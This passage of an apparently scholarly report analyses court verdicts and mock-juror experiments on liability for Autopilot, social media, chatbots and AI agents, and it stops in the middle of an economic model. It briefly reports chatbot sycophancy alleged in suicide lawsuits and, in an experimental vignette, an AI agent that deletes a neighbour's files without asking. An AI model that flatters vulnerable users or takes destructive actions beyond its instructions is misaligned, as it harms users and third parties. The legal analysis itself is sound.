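| People hurt | Driver | Driver and two passengers | Two people outside the car |
| Main complaint | Car swerved on its own; airbag | Car steered off the road | System allowed misuse and did not brake |
| Was Autopilot on? | Claimant said so | Disputed | Yes, at least in part |
| Result | Tesla won | Tesla won | Tesla 33% at fault |

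The legal test does not explain the different outcomes well. Like Florida, California uses consumer-expectations and risk-benefit tests, and its risk-benefit test favours claimants more because the manufacturer has to justify the design, yet the California claimants lost. California's consumer-expectations test may since have become less useful in claims about complex systems. In a 2026 opinion reproduced by CounselStack (2026), a state appeal court considered a mother's claim that her Tesla had injured her after her toddler climbed in and set it moving. According to Notice Registry, which summarises court decisions, the court rejected the consumer-expectations test because ordinary consumers had no settled expectations about such an accident or the car's unusual safety systems. The mother had given up the risk-benefit argument, so she had no claim left.

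The victims' lack of fault mattered, but probably more for their compensation than for the finding of a defect. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves. A driver who bore 67 percent of the fault would recover nothing in most states. Benavides Leon and Angulo bore none, so the jury could blame the driver heavily and still compensate them. Lee's passengers, one of them a child, were also blameless, but they lost because the jury found no defect.

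On the available evidence, location explains little of the difference in outcomes. The Florida judges in the Banner case were much more favourable to Tesla than the Miami jury, although they were deciding only whether the estate could seek punitive damages. Timing may have mattered more. In 2024, after both California trials, the federal road-safety agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for how permissively it operated.

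The most convincing explanation for the different verdicts is that the claimants had to prove different things. Hsu and the Molander claimants said that the car had malfunctioned, so Tesla could blame the driver or question whether Autopilot was on. The Miami claimants could accept that the car had worked largely as designed and that McGee had been careless, because they argued that the design made such carelessness more likely and that Tesla could see it happening. The 23 strikeouts supported that argument. The evidence about marketing and data probably made the jurors angrier, and it may explain the punitive damages better than the finding of a defect. The judge in *Molander* had excluded some of Musk's statements, but Hsu's jurors knew the product's name and still accepted Tesla's warnings.

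Three trials are too few to show whether the differences in the table explain the verdicts. If none of those differences mattered and every Autopilot jury had the same one-in-three chance of finding against Tesla, one loss in three trials would still be the most likely outcome. The narrow vote in *Molander* also suggests that another jury could have reached a different verdict on the same evidence.

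### The cases that juries did not decide

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla refused the claimants' offer to settle for $60 million before the Miami trial. Ignoring legal costs, refusing would have made financial sense against a $243 million award only if Tesla put its chance of losing below about 25 percent. Two wins in California may have made it that confident. Tesla would still pay less than the offer if the appeal court struck out the punitive damages and left the rest unchanged.

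Since then, Tesla has settled more cases. In June 2026 it settled a suit over a 2023 Arizona crash that killed a pedestrian and involved Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver-assistance package (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza, who died when his Model S hit a parked fire truck in California. The judge had ruled in 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and that the family could pursue a fraud claim (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Lambert writes that Tesla lost badly the one time it let a fatal case reach a jury, which overlooks *Molander*. No later Autopilot or Full Self-Driving verdict had been reported by the time of that settlement.

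These settlements make the trial record harder to interpret. After Miami, a defendant might worry about the Arizona case because the victim was outside the car, and about the California case because it included a fraud claim based on Musk's statements. If Tesla settles the cases it most expects to lose, the next verdicts may favour it even if jurors have become less sympathetic. A suit filed in Texas in June 2026 could show whether Tesla does this. A Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy and killed a 76-year-old woman inside (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). It would be even harder to blame her than the couple on Card Sound Road, so Tesla has a strong reason to settle with her family before trial.

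## The verdict against Meta and YouTube, and the suits against chatbot makers

Thousands of young people, families and school districts have sued social media companies over addictive design. Unlike the Autopilot trials, the first test cases in Los Angeles came from a random draw. These bellwether trials show both sides how juries respond to such claims. In the first, which ended on 25 March 2026, the jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google's YouTube. Chatbot makers now face similar suits, but their systems generate the words that the families complain about, which changes both the evidence and the defences.

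### Seven questions for the jury

The plaintiff was a 20-year-old Californian whom court papers call K.G.M. and her lawyers called Kaley. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram by 11. She testified that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance, as she compared herself with others online. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

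On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jurors had to answer seven questions, which amounted to the following:

1. Was YouTube negligent in designing or operating its platform?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming Kaley?
3. Should YouTube have known that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Should it have known that users would not realise the danger?
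5. Did it fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform company have warned?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in harming Kaley?

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions. They also found Meta liable, as Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The same two jurors disagreed with the other ten throughout. If two of the ten had changed their minds, Kaley would have been one vote short of the nine she needed. The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days.

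The first two questions concern negligence in general and the other five concern warnings. A jury that answered no to question 1 would still have gone on to question 3, so an appeal court that rejected one of the two theories might uphold the compensation on the other. None of the questions mentions a defect, a safer alternative design or the cost of a precaution. The answers don't show which feature the jurors blamed.

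### Why the jury decided negligence and not defect

The product claims never reached the jury, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes, although it argues that platforms ought to count as products. Some accounts still describe the outcome as a product verdict. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that a jury had for the first time found that social media apps should be treated as defective products, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green wrote that the jury had applied product liability logic.

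In *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles Superior Court, October 2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state suits, had dismissed the product liability claims. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks only whether the law offers a remedy. She reasoned that courts created product liability for mass-produced goods whose buyers had no dealings with the maker and no way of judging the goods. Social media companies, by contrast, deal directly with their users, and their algorithms tailor the experience to each one. She also thought a risk-benefit test would be hard to apply, because nobody had defined what a social media site has to do. The plaintiffs had listed 22 alternative designs without saying what purpose they should serve.

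Kuhl thought the allegations described a course of conduct, which was better judged under negligence. If the plaintiffs were right, the harmful parts of the platforms were "features", not "bugs". The warning claim took longer to resolve because she had dismissed the original version along with the other product claims. The plaintiffs then revised it so that it did not depend on a product. When the companies objected at a hearing in October 2024, Kuhl replied that the duty to warn was not strictly limited to products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Addiction Bid Gets Skeptical Judge Hearing* (2024). Questions 3 to 7 on the verdict form come from that claim.

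The companies also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars treating a platform as the publisher of information someone else provided. Kuhl let the plaintiffs sue over features but not over decisions to allow particular posts. She applied the same distinction to expert witnesses and admitted 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on whether social media harms young people in general (*Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025)). At trial, jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos.

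Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing a parallel group of suits, reached a different result about a month after Kuhl's 2023 ruling. She allowed some design-defect claims to go ahead as product liability and dismissed others under Section 230, Courthouse News reported. Her court therefore treats the apps as products for some purposes, while Kuhl's does not.

### What seems to have persuaded the jurors

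Kaley's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting children. According to one, to win with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens". Another reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that safety had always been a priority. The damaging papers in the Ford and General Motors cases compared costs and savings, but these documents suggested that Meta knew children were using the app and wanted more of them. That made it easier to find that the company should have foreseen the danger.

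Losing the product claims may therefore have done little harm to Kaley's case. She had to prove carelessness, but that let her lawyers focus on what managers knew. Rheingold, the claimants' lawyer who called negligence "hot" and strict liability "cold", would have expected this to help her.

The companies' main defence was about causation. Meta's lawyers pointed to records of abuse at home and argued that none of Kaley's therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. But Kaley had to show only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, not the sole cause, and ten jurors accepted that it was. YouTube's lawyers argued that she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for an average of about one minute a day. The jury still assigned 30 percent of the responsibility to YouTube and 70 percent to Meta. Jurors may have cared more about how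 YouTube worked than about how much she used Shorts, or they may have blamed autoplay, a different feature.

Two jurors spoke to reporters afterwards. The foreman said the jury had followed the law and tried to keep emotion out of its discussions. A juror named Victoria said, "We wanted them to feel it." Neither explained which evidence had mattered most.

The size of the award is hard to reconcile with Victoria's remark. The jury set compensation at $3 million and found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed punitive damages. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, then showed the jurors a jar of M&Ms in which each sweet stood for a billion dollars of the companies' worth. They awarded another $3 million, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).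 Meta takes in $2.1 million of revenue in less than six minutes. The punitive damages equalled the compensation, whereas the Pinto jury had set them at 44 times the compensation.

Kuhl refused a new trial in June 2026, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content" (Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026)). Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). The appeal will probably center on the distinction between design and content. An endless feed of dull videos would not hold anyone's attention, so the harm presumably came from design and content together, and an appeal court could decide that jurors cannot separate them.

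### New Mexico, the states and the cases that settled

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, more than 60 times Kaley's award, for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. State investigators had posed as children online and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded. The jurors had to decide whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, and did not need to find that it had caused a particular child's illness.

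| Claimant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Kaley (K.G.M.), March 2026 | Jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube |
| New Mexico, child safety, March 2026 | Jury awarded $375 million against Meta |
| Florida teenager, July 2026 | YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled; he dropped his claim against Meta |
| First school district chosen for trial | All the companies settled |
| Nearly all states and territories, August 2026 | Meta settled for up to $18 billion |
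| New Mexico, privacy, October 2026 | Judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury verdict |
| Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., autumn 2026 | All four companies settled |

None of the later Los Angeles test cases produced a verdict. The companies came closest to a win in July, when the Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In the autumn trial, Meta settled with one plaintiff just before jury selection and, two days after it began, with the other, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled the following Monday (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)).

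The random draw should have made these trials a better sample than the Autopilot cases, but the settlements undid much of that advantage. Both sides had reasons beyond the case at hand to avoid a verdict. About 2,000 similar suits were pending when Kaley won, and at $6 million each, they would cost the companies $12 billion. For lawyers who represent many of the plaintiffs, a loss in one weak case could lower the settlement value of all the others.

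Meta's August settlement ended a trial and committed the company to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement. In New Mexico's separate privacy case, jurors found more than 43 million violations and the judge set a penalty of $25 billion, as Schuettler (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. That is about $580 per violation. The jury rejected the claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. Meta had argued that the state had not proved that the company's statements harmed anyone, and it plans to appeal.

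### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important ruling on whether a chatbot can be a product came from Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined to rule, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

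No jury tested either point. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The ruling still shows other claimants one way around Kuhl's objection, but it comes from a trial court in another state and does not bind judges in California.

Kuhl's reasons for refusing to call social media a product fit chatbots quite well. A chatbot is intangible and adapts to each user even more closely than a feed does. Its purpose is also hard to define, since the same system helps with homework, drafts contracts and keeps lonely people company. But every user of a given version talks to the same model, so a flaw in it can reach millions of people, much like a flaw in a mass-produced machine.

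Some plaintiffs prefer to call the chatbot a service. In March 2026, for example, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had in effect practised law without a licence. The law firm Epstein Becker Green considers the service approach friendlier to defendants. Kaley's case casts doubt on that, because the jury found malice even though Meta and YouTube had avoided the product label.

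### Raine and the other suits in San Francisco

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging strict liability and negligence. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Many more suits followed. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen in California by October 2026, when they added four more, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the suits are now in a single coordinated proceeding, which California also used for the social media suits. One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came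 up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026). When the report came out on 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### Recommended posts and generated text

Section 230 should help chatbot makers much less than it helped social media companies. It covers information that someone else provided, and Kuhl summarized the case law as allowing a company to be held liable for its own speech, within the limits of the First Amendment. Nobody else wrote the reply that a particular ChatGPT user received, though OpenAI might argue that the chatbot's sentences derive from text that other people wrote. The Munich judges who ruled against Google treated its AI summaries as the company's own words for similar reasons.

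A jury in a chatbot case would therefore probably read the conversations. Kaley's lawyers could not rely on the content of the posts she saw, so they had to persuade jurors with company documents and evidence about the platforms' features. The Raine family's lawyers could show jurors every message the chatbot sent the Raines' son. Those messages could be far more powerful evidence, but the transcript would also include every suggestion that he get help.

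The free speech defence, by contrast, may be stronger for chatbots. California courts have usually protected speakers blamed for a death. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the court barred a family's claim that song lyrics had led to a suicide, because the music went to the general public and the family could not show that its makers had intended to bring about imminent suicides. But in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's highest court held a radio station liable for a death after it encouraged listeners to race through city streets for cash prizes.

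A chatbot's reply falls between the song and the radio contest. It goes to one person, who may have just written about wanting to die, so the reasoning about a general audience does not apply. But nobody at the company chose the words or intended the result. A court that requires intent would favour OpenAI, while a court that asks whether the company created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk would favour the families.

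Plaintiffs can try to avoid the problem as Kaley did, by suing over design. They might blame missing age checks, or a system that keeps a conversation going when it should stop. Some suits also object to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Like infinite scroll, sycophancy keeps people engaged, but it consists of words. Jurors could not tell whether a chatbot had been sycophantic if the judge told them to ignore what it wrote. If the judge let them consider it, OpenAI could argue on appeal that they had punished speech. Kuhl's compromise will therefore work for some complaints about chatbots, but probably not for complaints about sycophancy.

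### Proving that a conversation led to a death

Kaley's injuries were depression and a distorted body image, which developed over years and which she could describe to the jury herself. In a suicide case, the defendant can argue that the death was the person's own act. American courts have traditionally held that suicide breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions, such as when the defendant's conduct caused the mental illness that led to it. The families would also face the argument Meta used against Kaley, that the person had been ill or unhappy for other reasons.

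The Los Angeles verdict suggests that this second argument will not always succeed. The jurors heard a lot about Kaley's home life and still found that the platforms were a substantial factor. A chatbot transcript may also be better evidence of a link than anything her lawyers had, because it is dated and shows how the user's state of mind changed. But if the user wrote about suicide before mentioning it to the chatbot, the defence could use the record too.

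Age is likely to matter in both kinds of case. Question 3 on Kaley's verdict form was about danger to minors, and her lawyers built their case on a child's vulnerability. OpenAI's general warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes protected it against Walters, an experienced adult. They would be a weaker defense against a family whose child had become dependent on ChatGPT, since a warning about accuracy barely addresses dependency. An adult plaintiff would probably face harder questions about personal responsibility, as Tesla's drivers did.

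### The states' suits over ChatGPT and children

State governments can avoid most of these difficulties by suing over what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed suits on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI told people, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite conversations about suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, the collection of children's data, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and California has sued separately over the July break-in at Hugging Face.

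Meta's experience suggests that the states' suits could cost OpenAI more than the families' suits. A state does not normally have to show that a chatbot caused a particular death, and penalties can grow with the number of violations. The states do have to prove that a statement was misleading, and the New Mexico privacy jury found against Meta on its statements about users' data but not on those about removing harmful content. A specific promise, such as an age rating, may similarly be easier to challenge than a general claim to be "trustworthy and reliable".

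The October suits have the same lawyers and large passages of identical text, but the states filed them separately. Including Florida's suit, many of the same claims are now before nine state courts. If several go to judgment, researchers could compare how different judges and juries treat nearly the same allegations against the same company, which real litigation rarely allows. A joint settlement like Meta's would prevent that comparison.

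## Experiments in which people judge harms caused by AI

So many of the Autopilot and social media suits settled that their verdicts are a poor guide to how people usually judge such claims. Experiments avoid this problem. Most experiments on AI measure how people divide blame among a machine, its maker and its user, and a study from November 2026 also calculates what that division would cost each party.

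### When jurors cannot blame the machine

For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 American adults online to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases. In every case the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used a generative AI system and the company that built and ran it.

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared the recordings online, and a swindler used one to extract a ransom from her husband.
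- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI system's warning to see a doctor, fasted on a friend's advice and ended up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The company trained the chatbot on it, and other users then extracted long passages.
- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to speed up his website, and it deleted the files of a neighbour who shared the server.

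Participants first learned that fault means a lack of reasonable care that made a difference to the outcome and could foreseeably lead to such harm. In phase 1, they divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so in phase 2 they divided the fault among the other three. In phase 3, they learned how the law converts percentages into money and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed what each defendant might have to pay.

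In phase 1, 36 percent of participants put some fault on the AI system in at least one of their cases. They did so most often when the system itself had done the damage. About 40 percent of answers on the manuscript and 37 percent on the deleted files put some fault on the system, compared with 10 percent on the weight-loss plan. One participant gave the agent 65 percent of the fault for the deleted files and assigned no separate blame to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Participants who thought of chatbots as having minds were hardly more likely than others to blame the system.

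Jurors in a real trial would have to put that fault somewhere else. If a company should be liable for its AI system as an employer is for an employee, the system's share should be added to the company's. But in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system (73 percent), the share of the victim, the user or both rose instead. Only the victim's share rose in 23 answers, only the user's in 31, and both in 17.

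The 73 percent figure probably overstates the problem because it includes participants who scaled up the three remaining shares proportionally until they added to 100. American law usually redistributes the share of a defendant who cannot pay in the same way. In 27 percent of the answers, the victim or the user received more fault than proportional scaling would have given them. Both figures count answers, so neither shows how much fault moved.

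### What the shift costs in dollars

When several defendants are at fault, the amount the victim can collect from each depends on how the law divides liability among them. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, as with Tesla's share of the compensation in the Miami case. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant at fault. Under either rule, courts usually first subtract the victim's own share of the fault from the award.

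Three participants gave identical answers about the manuscript in phase 1, assigning 10 percent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI system. In phase 2, each reassigned the system's 15 percent differently. The table shows what the author would collect on a loss of $100,000 if the editor had no money.

| Where the 15% went | Author | Company | Editor | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
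|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| To all three, in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| To the author and editor, with some of the company's share | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

In the top row, the author is entitled to $90,000 after losing 10 percent for his own fault. Under proportionate liability, the company pays $55,000 and the author doesn't recover the editor's $35,000 share. Under joint and several liability, the company pays the full $90,000. With the juror in the bottom row, the author recovers $25,000 less under proportionate liability and $15,000 less under joint and several liability. Joint and several liability makes the company cover fault that jurors shift to the user, but the author still loses whatever they shift to him.

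Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Nevada and Oregon have kept the rule for some kinds of pollution, and the European Union's new product directive applies it when several businesses are liable for the same damage. Under this rule, whether a company is assigned any fault matters much more than how much. If jurors assign 1 percent of the fault for a $100,000 loss to the victim, 1 percent to the company and 98 percent to a penniless user, the company owes $99,000.

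### Do jurors adjust the percentages?

Under some liability rules, a small change in the percentages of fault makes a large difference in money. Such a rule could tempt jurors to find a rich company slightly at fault so that the victim gets paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in phase 3 with four such rules, including joint and several liability and a rule that gives nothing to a victim who is 50 percent or more at fault. Of the 258 answers from participants who learned one of these rules, 10 crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned rules without a threshold. Learning a threshold rule made an answer about four percentage points more likely to end up on the side that favoured the victim, an effect that only just reached statistical significance.

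The participants who did cross a threshold never mentioned the money. One lowered the victim's share of fault from 50 to 49 percent and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10 to exactly 51 percent, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe.

The design probably made such changes rarer than they would be in court. Participants could see their earlier answers, and most had no reason to change them. Of the 69 answers from participants who learned the 50 percent rule, only 27 had put the victim's fault between 50 and 70 percent, and three of those 27 then dropped below 50. Participants who learned about joint and several liability judged cases in which the company had not contributed to the harm, and they were not told whether the user could pay.

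Real verdicts show a much larger difference. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) compared 823 American jury verdicts from 2001 and 2005. Some came from states with a "pure" rule, where a victim who is 70 percent at fault still recovers 30 percent of the loss. The others came from states with a "modified" rule, where a victim who is more than 50 percent at fault recovers nothing. Juries in nearly all of these states know the rule.

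| Victim's share of fault | Pure rule | Modified rule | Pure rule, with most claims above 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 59% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% | 14% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 19% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% | 8% |

Part of the gap must be a selection effect, because people who expect to bear most of the blame have little reason to sue in a state with the modified rule. The last column estimates this effect alone by removing about seven in ten of the pure-rule verdicts that assign the victim more than 50 percent of the blame, then recalculating the shares. The result roughly matches the column for the modified rule, except that real juries assign the victim 40 to 49 percent of the blame in about five more verdicts per hundred. Best and Donohue point out that lawyers cannot predict percentages accurately enough for their choice of cases to produce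 this surplus just under the threshold. The most likely explanation is that some juries lower the victim's share so that the victim receives some compensation.

That adjustment could matter a great deal to an AI company. Suppose a user ignored a chatbot's warnings and lost $1 million, and the jurors think the user was 55 percent to blame. In a state with the modified rule, the company owes nothing if they write 55 on the form and $510,000 if they write 49. Jurors might offset this by lowering the damages. In an earlier experiment that Best and Donohue describe, mock jurors who knew the rule did so, and the total paid was about the same. In the real verdicts, however, damages did not differ significantly between the two kinds of state.

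Nguyen and colleagues take their results as a sign that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. That conclusion is reasonable for companies that did nothing wrong, but in most lawsuits the company's fault is debatable, and jurors can easily justify assigning it a small share of the blame.

### The driver or the car

Experiments on automated driving have produced mixed results on whether people judge machines or humans more harshly. In five studies, Awad et al. (2020) described to participants a car with a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine. When only one made a mistake that killed a pedestrian, participants mostly blamed that one, whether it was a person or a machine. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

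In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, participants rated blame from 0 to 100. When a machine was driving and a person should have corrected its mistake, as with Autopilot, the person scored 70 and the car or its maker 60. When a machine driving alone made the same mistake, the car or its maker scored 76. A human backup therefore seems to reduce the blame placed on the manufacturer.

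Awad and Levine expected juries to be lenient toward carmakers for this reason. But the gap in blame between human and machine was 17 points in the first two studies, 11 when the stories looked like newspaper articles, and less than 3 when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read the same kind of article. A gap that small could easily disappear once jurors hear evidence about the maker. The Miami jury did blame the driver twice as much as Tesla, but it also heard that Tesla had recorded his 23 strikeouts.

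Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) got the opposite result in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. Across two studies, 515 participants read several stories about a car with a single driver. Some read that a person had made the mistake and others that a machine had, and participants blamed the machine more. They did not think machines were better drivers, since they expected machines to make more mistakes than people. Franklin and colleagues could not rule out the explanation that people hold machines to a higher standard.

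The lack of a second driver to share the blame can't fully explain the difference, because Awad and Levine also tested cars with a single driver and found almost the same blame for a person and a machine that failed to swerve, about 76 each. The difficulty of the situation may also matter. Awad and Levine described a simple mistake, and in Franklin and colleagues' larger study the gap in blame was clear for complicated and unfamiliar situations but uncertain for simple ones. People may be less willing to excuse a machine for a mistake they would understand in a person.

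Even for cars with shared control, studies disagree on whether people blame the automation or the human more. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study in which people were more likely to blame the automation and the manufacturer than the person supervising it. But *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people fault the supervising driver even for crashes the driver could not reasonably have avoided. Supervision is difficult because people's attention drifts and they need time to work out what is happening. Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people hold users of driverless cars responsible, even though the users have no control, because they expect users to have foreseen the risk.

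### Professional judges

In Rachlinski and Wistrich's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), 967 sitting American trial judges read about an accident caused by either a self-driving car or a human driver. Some judges decided who was responsible, and they assigned more responsibility to the self-driving car than to the human driver on identical facts. Others set compensation, and they awarded more when the car had been driving itself, although the injury and the defendant were the same.

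The second result is more surprising because compensation is supposed to depend only on the victim's loss. If judges react this way in real cases, a developer would pay more than a human driver for the same injury, even under a rule that treats the two alike. The results match those of Franklin and colleagues, who also studied cars without a second driver, and suggest that legal training does not remove the bias.

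### Doctors who follow or override AI advice

Some legal scholars have worried that malpractice law will discourage doctors from using AI, since a doctor who follows unusual advice departs from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024. It also tested German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, and compared them with ordinary Germans.

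All participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| Dose given | Dose the AI system recommended | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
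|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

Americans and German physicians judged an unusual dose more favourably when the AI system had recommended it, so the advice gave the doctor some protection. German adults judged the dose almost the same either way. When the advice was unusual, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it similarly, though there were too few physicians to rule out a difference of more than half a point in their ratings.

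Every average is above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally leaned towards finding the doctor's decision reasonable, and a difference of half a point might not change many verdicts. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The consequences for developers are less clear, because the study did not cover them. If following the AI's advice protects the doctor, an injured patient has more reason to sue the company that supplied the AI.

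### What a trial would add

None of these experiments included opposing lawyers. In Cupp and Polage's mower experiment, lawyers' arguments almost halved the share of jurors who would award money under strict liability, a bigger effect than most reported here. In the deleted-files case, the victim's lawyer would surely have told the participant who excused the company that the company had designed the agent to act without asking.

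The participants also decided alone. Deliberation could correct misunderstandings like that one, and there is some evidence that real juries take the law seriously. *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations* (Diamond, Murphy and Rose, 2012) examined the discussions of fifty real civil juries and rejected the common belief that jurors either ignore their instructions or are hopelessly confused by them. But discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, as it did with punitive damages.

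As in Jaeger's tests of the Hand formula, the written cases presented as settled some facts that the two sides would dispute in a trial. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. Nguyen and colleagues gave theirs one-line statements about who could have prevented the harm, for example that the company could easily have made the agent ask before deleting files. The participants saw no internal documents like those that hurt Ford and Meta. They always knew that harm had occurred, so the results include any hindsight bias.

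Online samples leave out many of the people who serve on juries. Nguyen and colleagues accepted only people with a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 who opened the survey gave up. Tacconelli and colleagues dropped more than 40% of participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks. People who read carefully enough to pass such checks may follow a legal rule more closely than ordinary jurors would.

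## How unevenly applied standards change a developer's choice of care

The trials and experiments suggest how adjudicators may judge a company after an accident, but a developer has to choose its precautions beforehand, without knowing how a court will judge them. That uncertainty can lead it to spend too little or too much on safety. Which happens depends mainly on how quickly the chance of losing in court falls as the developer takes more care. The developer also chooses what to test and write down, and those records may become evidence against it.

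### Craswell and Calfee's model

Richard Craswell and John Calfee set out the classic model in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission, and published their analysis the next year as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In the terms of the Hand formula, the best level of care minimises B + P × L, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. A firm minimises what it expects to pay itself. If q is the chance that an adjudicator will hold it liable after an accident, that sum is

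B + q × P × L

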